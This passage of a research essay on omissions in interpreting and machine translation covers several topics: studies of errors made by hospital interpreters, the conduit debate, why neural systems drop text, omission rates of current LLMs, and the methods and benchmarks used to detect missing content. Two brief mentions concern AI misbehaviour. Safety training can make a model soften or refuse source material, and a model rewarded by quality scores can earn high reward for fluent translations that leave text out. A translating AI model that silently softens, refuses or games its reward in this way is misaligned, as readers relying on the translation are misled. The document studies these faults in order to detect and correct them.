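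The best-known counts from medicine are in *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (2003), by the American paediatrician Glenn Flores and his colleagues. They recorded 13 visits to a hospital outpatient clinic with interpreting between English and Spanish. Professional hospital interpreters worked in six of the visits. Untrained stand-ins, including nurses, social workers and a patient's 11-year-old sibling, interpreted in the other seven.

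The researchers found 396 errors in the transcripts, or about 31 per visit. Omissions made up 52%, or about 16 per visit. The rest included wrong or non-existent words ("false fluency"), substitutions, additions and the interpreter's own opinions. The researchers judged that 63% of the errors could have had clinical consequences. Some interpreters left out questions about drug allergies, or instructions on how much antibiotic to give and for how long. One told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears.

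Professional interpreters made mistakes too. The researchers judged 53% of their errors potentially consequential, compared with 77% of the stand-ins' errors. The team worked from transcripts and did not follow the children afterwards, so it could not tell whether the errors harmed them. The study covered only 13 visits to one clinic, and the percentages could easily be different in another hospital.

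Flores and colleagues later published a larger study, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (2012). They recorded 57 visits to two paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts: 20 with professional interpreters, 27 with stand-ins and 10 with no interpreter. They found 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, which was almost the same rate as before, but judged only 18% potentially consequential. The share was 12% with professionals, 22% with stand-ins and 20% with no interpreter.

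The drop from 63% to 18% is large, but emergency visits differ from outpatient ones, and people can disagree about which errors might matter clinically. The count of errors is therefore probably more reliable than the share judged potentially consequential. In the later study, professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, against 33 for those with less, and only 2% of the better-trained group's errors were potentially consequential. Years of experience showed no such association.

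These figures show that using a human interpreter is a weak guarantee of accuracy unless one knows who the interpreter was. They aren't a benchmark for machines, because errors per visit can't be compared directly with errors per sentence, and recorded conversation contains interruptions and half-finished remarks that written test sentences lack.

### The conduit dispute

Critics of strict codes often attack the "conduit" model, in which the interpreter passes words from one person to another and adds nothing. A federal appeals court applied this model in *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), holding that an interpreter's words could count as the original speaker's own statement if the interpreter had acted as a "language conduit". Otherwise the words might be hearsay, second-hand evidence that courts generally exclude. The court considered who had supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter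 had a motive to mislead, how skilled they were and whether people later acted in line with the words as interpreted.

Researchers who recorded real encounters found that interpreters did not always do what the codes require. Cecilia Wadensjö's *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998) draws on interviews in Sweden between Russian speakers and officials or medical staff. She compared what people said with what the interpreter then said. Interpreters lengthened some statements, shortened others and left some out entirely. They also added statements of their own, for instance to ask for clarification or to get a speaker to continue. She concluded that interpreters coordinate a conversation as well as translate it.

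Cynthia Roy's *Interpreting as a Discourse Process* (2000) analyses a meeting between a professor and a deaf student. When both started at the same time, the interpreter could not convey both, so one had to wait, and the interpreter's choice influenced who got to speak. This is hard to reconcile with the conduit model, because even a perfectly accurate interpreter would have faced the same choice.

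Small cuts also change how listeners see a speaker. For *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), Susan Berk-Seligson played mock jurors recordings of a Spanish-speaking witness with an English interpretation that either kept or dropped the witness's polite forms of address. Those who heard the polite version found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. A "sir" adds almost no information to an answer about where a car was parked, so it would be an obvious choice for a strategic omission.

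The critics are right that the conduit model describes interpreting poorly, but it may still be a good rule. Berk-Seligson's result is a reason to be stricter about completeness, because interpreters may not know which details listeners respond to. And if interpreters can't avoid influencing a conversation, they have more reason to tell people when they do it on purpose.

Professional bodies define the interpreter's role differently. According to Ozolins, in *Rewriting the AUSIT Code of Ethics*, practitioners debated their role and autonomy extensively during the Australian revision, but the resulting code still confines them to conveying messages. The health-care council, NCIHC, defines the role more broadly. Its *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes interpreting as a "practice profession", like nursing or teaching, whose members judge an action partly by its results. Its *Principles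 and Standards*, from an earlier version of the draft, gives interpreters the task of managing the social and cultural side of communication.

Judging interpretations by their results could give interpreters an excuse to soften messages, since a milder message often makes for a calmer appointment. To prevent this, the council's draft forbids interpreters to manipulate a message to steer someone's choice, and NCIHC's supplements include the case of a rude surgeon. The interpreter kept the rudeness in the interpretation and later asked whether the patient wanted it raised with the surgeon, a choice the patient would not have had if the interpreter had made the surgeon sound pleasant. The patient declined, explaining that surgical skill mattered more than social skill.

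### Noticing an omission and answering for it

Human interpreters omit a great deal, so an AI intermediary that sometimes drops a sentence is failing a standard that people don't reliably meet either. The codes are still useful because they are written on the assumption that mistakes will happen, and they make someone responsible for dealing with them.

An interpreter who sees a patient look puzzled can check whether something went wrong, and others can question the interpreter later. AUSIT's code in Australia requires interpreters to testify to the accuracy of their interpreting and, on request, to explain their choice of words. AUSIT also investigates complaints. In Nevada, an interpreter can be removed from the court's list for a code violation. An AI system can generate an explanation of its wording on request, but such an explanation is not testimony.

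Napier's unconscious omissions limit the comparison, because interpreters can't correct what they never noticed. Someone else in the room who knows both languages, such as a bilingual lawyer or relative, has to catch these omissions, and often there is nobody. People who write guidance for AI interpreting can borrow the duty to correct errors from the codes, but in most court codes that duty applies only once the interpreter has discovered the error. For an AI system, the duty would have to begin earlier, by requiring the provider or the institution using the system to look for errors.

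## Why translation systems drop text, and how often

Interpreters omit things because they mishear, forget or decide that a point can be left out. Translation systems drop text for other reasons, and the best understood one is arithmetic.

### Why a shorter translation can score higher

A neural translation system gives each word of a possible translation a probability, based on the source sentence and the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole translation. Because the product of many small numbers soon becomes tiny, programs add up logarithms instead:

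log *P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> log *P*(*y*<sub>*j*</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub> … *y*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, *x*)

In this formula *x* is the source sentence, *y* is the translation and *y*<sub>*j*</sub> is its *j*th word. Each probability is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and each added word lowers the score.

If a full translation has 20 words with an average log-probability of −0.30, it scores 20 × −0.30 = −6.0. A cut version with 12 words averaging −0.35 scores 12 × −0.35 = −4.2. The cut version scores higher, even though its words are less likely on average. With natural logarithms, its probability under the system is about six times that of the full version.

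The system treats the end of a sentence as a symbol with its own probability, and good training should make that symbol very unlikely while part of the source remains untranslated. If stopping early added another −8 to the cut version's score, the full translation would easily outscore it. In practice the penalty is often too small, perhaps because a system that scores one word at a time is bad at estimating how much probability the remaining words will use up.

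A common remedy, length normalisation, divides each score by the number of words. The full version then scores −0.30 against −0.35, so the system chooses it. But this corrects only for length, and a translation can have the right number of words and still lack a clause if it is wordy elsewhere.

Researchers noticed missing text soon after neural systems appeared. The older statistical systems built a translation phrase by phrase and kept a list of the source words they had translated, so they could not finish until they had accounted for every word. Neural systems had no such list, and they translated some phrases twice and skipped others, which became known as the coverage problem. Some researchers added a running record of how much attention each source word had received, to steer the system towards the neglected ones. This helped, but a system can attend to a word without conveying its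 meaning. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (Wu, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) describes omission as a long-standing problem that is more pronounced when an LLM does the translating.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) provides striking evidence of the bias towards short translations. A system with a vocabulary of 32,000 items has more possible translations of up to 20 words than the observable universe has atoms, so it cannot compare them all. Most systems of the time used beam search, which extends a handful of partial translations word by word and keeps only the highest-scoring few at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a much slower program that was certain to find the highest-scoring translation. Because a translation's score can only fall as words are added, the program could abandon any partial translation that scored worse than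 a complete one it had already found.

The test used 2,169 English news sentences, with German as the target language. For 51.8% of them, the highest-scoring translation was empty. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or parts of words). Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation, but only because it failed to find the highest-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

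A stronger system did better, but it still scored an empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out any translation shorter than a quarter of the source, many of the top-scoring translations were still less than half as long as the source. More thorough searching can therefore make translations worse. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes tests in which quality peaked with ten candidates and translations became too short with more.

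### How language models differ

LLMs usually draw each token from the likely candidates rather than searching for the best-scoring sentence. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose a token other than the most likely one. *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026) calls such systems non-deterministic, meaning that the same request can produce different translations. A sentence missing from one translation of the witness statement might therefore appear in the next.

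The scoring problem matters less for these models, because they never compare a finished 12-word translation with a finished 20-word one. Even the older system in Stahlberg and Byrne's study produced translations of about the right length when it took the most likely word at each step.

An LLM can also lose text by skipping a sentence. If it translates the first sentence of a statement and goes straight on to the third, each new word still fits well with the words before it, and nothing in the process sends the model back for the second. Another cause is safety training, which can make a model soften or refuse some material.

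### Faults in the training data and the vocabulary

Developers collect many of their training pairs from websites and documents that exist in two languages. Some pairs don't match. For instance, the German version of a page may lack a paragraph that the English version has. A system trained on such pairs learns to end some translations early.

Even a small share of bad training pairs could make a system favour empty translations. If one training pair in 100 had a blank target side, a system that learned this frequency exactly would give an empty translation a probability of 0.01, or a score of about −4.6. At −0.30 per word, every full translation of 16 words or more would score lower. This example is invented, but it fits the finding that long sentences are affected most. Bad data probably don't fully explain the bias, because Stahlberg and Byrne left one large web-crawled collection out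 of their training data and still found it.

Some systems cannot write certain characters. Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek (2025), in *Do Not Change Me*, tested whether eight translation systems copied items such as emojis, email addresses and bank account numbers correctly. They used 36,000 artificial sentences in English, German, Polish and Ukrainian. Five of the systems preserved fewer than 5.5% of emojis, because their vocabularies contained neither the emojis nor smaller units to build them from. Google Translate preserved 98.6%. If a message threatens someone only by putting a knife emoji after their name, dropping the emoji removes the threat from the translation.

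Account numbers survived better, but Google Translate still got about one in 20 wrong. The OPUS systems, a family of free translation models, got more than half wrong. These figures count altered numbers as well as missing ones. A bank will probably reject an account number with a wrong digit, but the recipient of a message has no way to notice a missing emoji.

### Long documents

Length is a problem even within a single sentence. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* tested models on invented languages. The models translated sentences of fewer than ten words well, but their accuracy dropped noticeably beyond 20 words. They had to work from a grammar in the prompt, which is harder than translating a language they already know.

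A model can read and write only a limited amount of text at once, so programs often split a long document into chunks and join the translations. If a split falls mid-sentence, the translation may omit half of that sentence.

Output limits can cut off the end of a translation. Developers set these limits in tokens, and a language that is rare in the training data usually needs more tokens per word. The Pali passages in *From Outliers to Errors*, for example, contain about 71,000 words and 345,000 tokens, nearly five per word. A translation into such a language would reach the limit much sooner than one into English. A text that breaks off in mid-sentence looks incomplete, but readers may not notice the cut if it falls at a full stop or if the next chunk follows directly.

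A different risk is that a model may write a repeated passage only once. Napier's interpreters sometimes did this deliberately. But if a witness says three times that she asked the neighbour to leave, the repetition is part of her evidence. The repetitive Pali scriptures would be a good place to study this, but the researchers removed near-duplicate passages before testing the models, so their results reveal little about it.

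The usual scoring programs are poorly suited to finding omissions. According to *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025), COMET accepts at most 512 tokens (roughly a page) each of source, translation and reference, and MetricX accepts 1,536 tokens in total. Researchers therefore have to cut longer documents into matching pieces before scoring them, which is hardest where text is missing.

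### Omission rates in two recent studies

In WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual competition for translation systems, professional translators marked errors in the competing translations, including omissions and additions. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) reassembled the English–German and Japanese–Chinese results into about 6,200 translated documents. Omissions made up 0.2% of the characters, not counting punctuation, for one language pair and 1.1% for the other.

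At the lower rate, ten pages of English (about 20,000 characters) would lose a short phrase, and at the higher rate two or three sentences. These are averages for systems that are now two years old, and few documents will match them. The fivefold gap could come from the languages, the systems or the annotators' habits.

For the Pali audit, which covers newer models, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3 each translate 1,700 passages into English in May 2026. They compared every translation with three published human ones, using a program that represents texts as points, with similar meanings close together. They flagged a translation as suspect if it lay more than 1.5 times as far from the centre of the human versions as those versions did on average. Three other LLMs then judged the 1,203 suspect translations without being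 told which model had written them. An error counted as major if it would seriously mislead someone who had only the translation.

| Model | Translations judged | Major errors | Share of those judged | Share of all 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 224 | 9 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 257 | 18 | 7.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 302 | 26 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 420 | 116 | 27.6% | 6.8% |

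Grok made 48 of the 52 major errors of omission or truncation, which affected 2.8% of its translations. The other three models made four between them in 5,100 translations. The total therefore does not show that current LLMs in general tend to omit text when translating from Pali. The ranking of the other three models by major errors is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

The researchers set the temperature to zero, so random sampling is unlikely to explain Grok's omissions. Difficult passages are not the main explanation either. Of the 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had major errors in only one model's translation, although the judges did not see every model's version of each passage.

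Grok's translations were about 6% longer than the human ones on average, and Gemini's were about 6% shorter. Anyone who checked only average length would have wrongly suspected Gemini, rather than Grok, of dropping text.

The true error rates are probably higher. One of the researchers checked 200 translations below the threshold by hand and found three major errors, so the roughly 5,600 translations that the judges never saw could easily contain dozens more. The method may also be better at finding large omissions than small ones, because a short missing clause might barely change a long passage's similarity to the human versions. In a separate comparison, the judges recognised only ten of the 15 major errors the researcher identified.

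### Additions that help and additions that invent

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied what LLMs add to translations. Both work for Language Weaver, a translation software business, and some of their examples come from its own work. They distinguish four types of addition:

- **Oscillatory:** the system repeats a word or symbol over and over.
- **Detached:** almost nothing in the output comes from the source. This type includes refusals.
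- **Partially detached:** the translation contains an extra chunk, such as "Certainly!" and an introductory phrase.
- **Minimally detached:** a few plausible words appear in an otherwise good translation.

Most readers would notice a word repeated 100 times or a chatbot's introduction, but the last type is much harder to notice. In one example, an English sentence was a warning about the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation named North Korea. The writer may well have meant North Korea, but the sentence does not name it, and in another article "its" could refer to Iran.

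Other additions help the reader. Italian translations expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" and turned the British hospital term "A&E" into the ordinary Italian phrase for an emergency department. Translators call this explicitation. Vasileva and Sim also approve of a translation that turned "Al's was around the corner" into "Al's shop was around the corner". That addition is less clear-cut than spelling out an abbreviation, because only the surrounding text could show that Al's was a shop.

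Translations can add very small details that have no basis in the source. One called a balcony's sea view "breathtaking" when the English did not, and another added that a large colour screen was bright. Such an addition hardly matters in a holiday advert, but a buyer could rely on one in a surveyor's report.

Translators marked 22 (11%) of 197 English segments that LLMs had translated into Italian in 2023 as containing an addition. The sample is small and the models are old, so current systems may do better. An alignment checker, which looks for target words with no match in the source, flagged another 59 segments, but only three were explicitation in the strict sense, where the translation spells out something implicit in the source. Most were false alarms, partly because one English word can need several in Italian. Helpful clarification was not very common in this sample, although the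 checker would have missed any one-word clarifications.

The distinction depends partly on the purpose of the translation. "New South Wales" follows from "NSW" in an article about Australian planning, so it adds no new claim. "North Korea" is an inference from general knowledge. A newspaper reader might welcome it, but a police officer needs to know whether the witness named the country or the system added it. Nord's square brackets would have shown which.

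### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Wastl and colleagues give their rates per character, the Pali audit per passage, and Vasileva and Sim per segment, which may contain one or more sentences. The choice of unit can greatly change a result. In the faithful English version of the witness statement, the sentence about the brother contains 26% of the letters and the word "not" contains 2%, so omitting the sentence looks 13 times as bad as omitting "not" when measured by characters. Measured by sentences, the two errors are equal, because each affects one sentence in four. Measured by documents, both give a rate of 100%, because there is only one document.

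Longer documents are also more likely to contain an omission. If every sentence had an independent 1% chance of losing something, a ten-sentence letter would have about a 10% chance of containing an omission, and a 100-sentence statement about a 63% chance. Omissions probably cluster, which would make the second figure lower. Even so, a system that seems reliable sentence by sentence can omit text from a large share of long documents.

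The studies also count different things. The WMT24 translators marked omissions of any seriousness, whereas the 2.8% for Grok includes only major ones, and only among translations that had already looked suspect. The rates depend on the difficulty of the test too. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reports that Alibaba researchers complained in October 2025 that existing tests hid many models' weaknesses by giving them near-zero hallucination rates. A police force choosing a system would need to know how often an omission changes the meaning of a document of the kind and length it handles, which it cannot work out from a rate per character.

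## Automatic detection of missing content

A bilingual reviewer can find omissions by comparing a translation with its source, but few institutions could pay someone to do that for every page. Researchers have therefore written programs that look for missing content. Most of these programs use only the source and the translation, an approach called reference-free detection, because a new document rarely comes with a correct human translation to compare with.

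### A test set with graded omissions

To test a detector, researchers need translations in which people have already marked the omissions. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of these in 18 translation directions, using translations produced by a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's free translation model. Ten directions are between English and languages with plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish), and six are between English and languages with little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). The other two are between Spanish and Yoruba, for which the model's training data contained no paired sentences.

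Professional translators marked the missing words in each source sentence and gave the whole translation one of four grades: no omission, one or two words missing, three or more words missing, or everything missing except perhaps a word or two. The grades depend only on the number of missing words, so a translation that lost the Portuguese witness's "not" would get the mildest grade of omission. One English sentence in the set says most televisions are made "in a way to please the general public", and its Spanish translation drops "in a way". A Spanish reader loses no meaning, but this omission would rank as worse because three words are missing.

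NLLB rarely omits text, so Dale and colleagues included many suspicious-looking translations in their dataset. In every translation direction, at least 17% of the translations contain an omission. The dataset is therefore good for comparing detectors but not for estimating how often omissions occur in ordinary use.

Detectors give each translation a suspicion score. Researchers usually judge these scores by ROC AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of faulty translations caught against the share of sound ones wrongly flagged, at every possible alarm threshold. ROC AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen translation with an omission scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The HalOmi version compares any two translations with different grades, so a detector also loses points for scoring a missing word as more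 suspicious than a missing sentence.

### Clues inside the translation model

The detector that needs the least extra computation averages the log-probabilities that the translation model has already assigned to the words in its translation, and treats a low average as a warning. This works well for hallucinations, which are translations with content unrelated to the source, because the model usually gave such words a low probability. For omissions, the detector averages only 0.56 on HalOmi, where chance would give 0.5. This is expected, because a translation that stops early can consist entirely of likely words.

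Dale and colleagues did better with a method they call ALTI<sup>T</sup>. It estimates how much each source word contributed to the model's choice of each translated word, then adds up the contributions for each source word. If many source words contributed little, the translation has probably left something out. One English-to-Spanish translation kept a sentence about how the discovery of a tomb in 1922 made its owner famous, but dropped the next sentence, which said that robbers had hardly touched the tomb. It scored 0.29, while a complete translation of another passage scored 0.56. But a correct translation of the exclamation "Jeez" scored only 0.36 and set off a false alarm.

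ALTI<sup>T</sup> was the best omission detector in the original HalOmi tests, with an average of 0.77. It needs access to the inside of the translation model, so the company that runs a translation service could use it, but a police force that pays for the service normally could not.

### Matching words

Word alignment needs only the source text and its translation. A program turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context, so that a word and its translation have vectors that are close together. It then measures the distance between the vectors of every source word and every target word and links the best matches. Source words without a link are possible omissions.

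Most word aligners are built on the assumption that the translation is correct, so they tend to link nearly every word to another. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) adds an empty "null" word that a word can link to when nothing else fits. The null word is the same distance from every real word, normally the median of all the distances between source and target words.

Take the Portuguese clause "Ele não tinha a faca" ("He did not have the knife") and the faulty translation "He had the knife". The distances here are invented:

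| | He | had | the | knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ele | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| não | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| tinha | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| a | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| faca | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The median is 0.7, so the null word is at a distance of 0.7 from every word. Each of the five Portuguese words has a weight of 0.20. Each of the four English words can receive at most 0.25, and the null word can receive any amount. The program looks for the way to distribute all the weight that gives the smallest total of weight times distance.

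All the weight of "Ele", "tinha", "a" and "faca" goes to "He", "had", "the" and "knife" respectively. The closest English word to "não" is "had", but "had" can take only 0.05 more. The other 0.15 goes to the null word, because every remaining English word is further away than 0.7. Since most of its weight is on the null word, "não" gets no link. The program then repeats this from English to Portuguese and keeps only the links found in both directions. Of the five source words, only "não" remains unmatched.

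The same missing "not" would be one word of a 30-word sentence, and harmless differences, such as the extra article in the Portuguese "o meu irmão" (literally "the my brother"), can easily outweigh it.

OTTAWA averages 0.79 on HalOmi's omissions, slightly above ALTI<sup>T</sup>, without access to the translation model. The null word contributed little to this result, since a similar aligner without it also reached 0.79. Huang and colleagues explain that many omissions in HalOmi are translations that stopped early. The remaining words still align correctly, so even an ordinary aligner leaves the lost ending unmatched. The null word helped more with hallucinations, where it raised the average from 0.72 to 0.79. OTTAWA was worse than the contribution method at identifying the exact words that are missing, scoring 0.71 against 0.78.

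Whole documents are harder to align because names, conjunctions and punctuation recur on every page. If a translation drops the word "brother" on page three but uses it on page seven, an aligner may link the source's page-three mention to the translation's page-seven one and report nothing missing. In August 2026, Wastl and colleagues released an aligner that narrows the search in stages. It puts the similarities between source and translation in a grid, with one text along each side, and divides the grid into four blocks. It keeps the blocks that match best on average, plus a margin around them, and ignores the rest. Then it halves the size of the blocks and repeats the process until it reaches single words.

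They tested this on the WMT24 documents. The ROC AUC for detecting omissions word by word rose from 0.83 to 0.87 for English–German and from 0.73 to 0.79 for Japanese–Chinese. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to list the matching words directly. Its error rate on single sentences ranged from 0.18 to 0.63, depending on the language pair, but on whole documents it was at least 0.93 in all six pairs, where 1 means the output is useless. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and its prompt included only one example, so a stronger model might do better.

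### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole sentence. Google's LaBSE model places a sentence and its translation close together, so a large distance between them suggests an error. LaBSE averages 0.72 on HalOmi's omissions. But a single distance can't show where content is missing, and Huang and colleagues found that LaBSE gives omissions and hallucinations similar scores.

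Quality estimation programs are trained on human ratings to predict how good a translation is. BLASER-QE, trained on about 123,000 rated translations, averages 0.74 on omissions. *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of two other programs, XCOMET and COMETKiwi, with the coverage of HalOmi translations, measured from 0 to 100. The scores were dependable for very poor translations and for nearly complete ones. When coverage was between 30 and 80, the scores did not rise steadily with it, and translations with serious gaps often scored well. The witness statement without the sentence about the brother is about three-quarters complete, so it would fall into this range. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced the coverage figures, so some of the disagreement could be due to its mistakes.

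This weakness also affects training, because developers use quality estimates as rewards for translation models. A model can then earn a high reward for a fluent translation that omits part of the source. To counter this, Wang and colleagues multiply the quality score by 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on how fully the translation matches the source.

They also found that the average log-probability rose steadily with coverage, which seems to conflict with its poor score of 0.56 for detecting omissions. One possible reason is that their test included hallucinations, which the average log-probability detects well. Another is that they calculated it with a newer and larger model.

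Longer passages weaken these scores further. Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, removed about a fifth of the sentences from translated documents and checked whether eight scoring programs gave the intact version a higher score. When the programs scored one sentence at a time, nearly all did so in at least 90% of cases. As the passages grew, the intact sentences diluted the effect of the missing ones. A scorer based on GPT-4o-mini was right 93% of the time with three sentences at once but 75% with nine. In practice there is no intact version to compare with, so detecting an omission is harder than in this test.

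### Deleting part of the source

*As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) checks whether a translation fits a shortened source better than the full one. In its example, a German translation omits the English words "after landing". The program splits the English sentence into phrases and deletes one phrase at a time, leaving the German unchanged. A translation model then calculates the average log-probability of the German words given the full English sentence and given each shortened one.

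Deleting a phrase from the English source should lower this score if the German conveys that phrase. Deleting "after landing" raises it because the German then matches the English more closely, so the program flags the phrase. A single score can't detect omissions, but comparing the scores for the full and shortened source can reveal them, and any translation model can compute these scores.

Vamvas and Sennrich tested the method, called contrastive conditioning, on news translations from 2020 in which people had marked the errors. Recall is the share of omissions that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Recall was 19% and precision 22% for English–German, compared with 62% and 26% for Chinese–English. A rival program, trained on artificial omissions, had a precision of 40% to 50% but a recall below 10%. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because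 a second check found that some apparent false alarms were omissions that all the original annotators had missed.

The method does not check for missing function words on their own. It deletes only phrases that contain a noun, main verb, adjective, number, adverb or interjection, and the grammatical scheme it uses classes the English "not" as a particle. It would therefore never test whether a translation from English has lost only the word "not".

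### Why one language pair was misleading

Before HalOmi, researchers had compared detectors of this kind mainly on German–English. Several of their conclusions failed in other languages. One method compares a model's attention (the weight it gives each source word as it writes) with the pattern in good translations. It had looked excellent for hallucinations in German–English, but across HalOmi's 18 directions it was close to chance, though it was more useful for omissions. Huang and colleagues give these averages for omissions:

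| Detector | Plenty of data (10 directions) | Little data (6) | Spanish–Yoruba (2) | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Source contributions (ALTI<sup>T</sup>) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Attention pattern | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Sentence embedding (LaBSE) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Quality estimation (BLASER-QE) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
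| Word alignment (OTTAWA) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

LaBSE and BLASER-QE are separate models trained on their own data, which contains little Kashmiri or Manipuri. They lose accuracy in the languages where the translation model is also weakest and readers most need a warning. ALTI<sup>T</sup> depends less on outside data because it examines the translation model itself.

A detector's score can change even when only the translation direction is reversed. ALTI<sup>T</sup> scores 0.89 from English into Spanish and 0.59 from Spanish into English. Each direction has fewer than 200 examples, so part of that gap is probably chance, but the gap is still a reason to distrust a ranking based on one language pair. Artificial errors are also a poor guide to how well detectors work. When Dale and colleagues disturbed a model to make it produce more errors, the detectors performed differently than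 on its natural mistakes. HalOmi is limited because all its translations come from one model.

### Rare omissions and false alarms

ROC AUC doesn't depend on how common omissions are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose 50 of 10,000 translated sentences contain an omission, and a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 40 omissions, misses 10 and raises about 498 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct.

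In general, if *p* is the share of sentences with an omission, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If omissions occurred in 17% of sentences, the lowest share in any HalOmi translation direction, 77% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A detector can therefore look reliable on a test set with many errors but perform poorly in use. In the first example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4% for half the alarms to be correct.

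A detector with 7% precision can still save a bilingual reviewer a lot of work. The reviewer would find 40 of the 50 omissions by reading 538 sentences instead of 10,000. The detector is much less useful to the police officer who reads no Portuguese. She would see a warning on roughly one sentence in 19. Nearly all of these warnings would be false, and she couldn't tell which ones were right.

Language models have the same difficulty when used as detectors. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested whether models could label English–German translations as acceptable or critically wrong, a category that includes omissions and other serious errors. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-4o scored 0.96 for spotting bad translations in a partly artificial set where half were bad, but 0.52 in a set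 from the WMT competition where 5.5% were bad.

The two sets also contain different kinds of error, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. Training helped a great deal. After further training on about 170,000 labelled translations, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.91 on the set with 5.5% errors, but only 0.65 on an older set with subtler errors. Few language pairs have that many labelled examples.

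### Can language models find a gap?

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 language models could find missing text when no translation was involved. Each model was given an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and was asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes from GitHub. A basic file-comparison program could find all the missing lines exactly.

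| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The same kind of model is very good at finding text that doesn't belong. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5%. The models were worse at finding missing lines when fewer had been removed, which is a bad sign for translation, where most omissions are isolated. Letting two of the models reason first raised their scores by only 7.9% on average, although the reasoning was nearly three times as long as the typical document.

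Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the attention mechanism. To choose its next word, a model compares a query with a "key" for each piece of text in its input, and draws most on the pieces whose keys match. A deleted line has no key, so the query has nothing to match. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when a marker such as "missing line" filled each gap. But the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help under almost any explanation. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

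A checker without the original has an even harder task. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues gave models answer keys meant to list all the words with a certain meaning. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added and some had two correct words removed. The models had to say what to delete and what to add.

The two smaller models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the wrong additions but only 10% and 15% of the omissions. The largest, with 72 billion, caught 38% of the omissions, largely by suggesting more words of every kind. For each key that was already correct, it proposed about 5.5 unsupported additions, compared with about one for the smaller models.

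Because people can disagree about synonyms, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.1 and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", for a list of 15 words that the model could see. The model caught 94% of the wrong additions and 64% of the omissions, which looks much better, but it also proposed deletions on 64% of the correct keys and additions on 54%. After subtracting these false alarms, its advantage was 30 percentage points for wrong additions and 9 for omissions, and the 9-point advantage could be due to chance.

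A checker has to think of the missing words itself when the text is an answer key about synonyms, but when the text is a translation, it can find the candidates in the source. It could go through the source one statement at a time and judge whether the translation conveys each one. Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to work better than a general request to find omissions, because the models judged single words much more accurately than they compiled complete lists. Reasoning also helps with simple rules, and it raised GPT-5.1's F1 for writing such lists from 0.67 to 0.98.

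### Present but wrong

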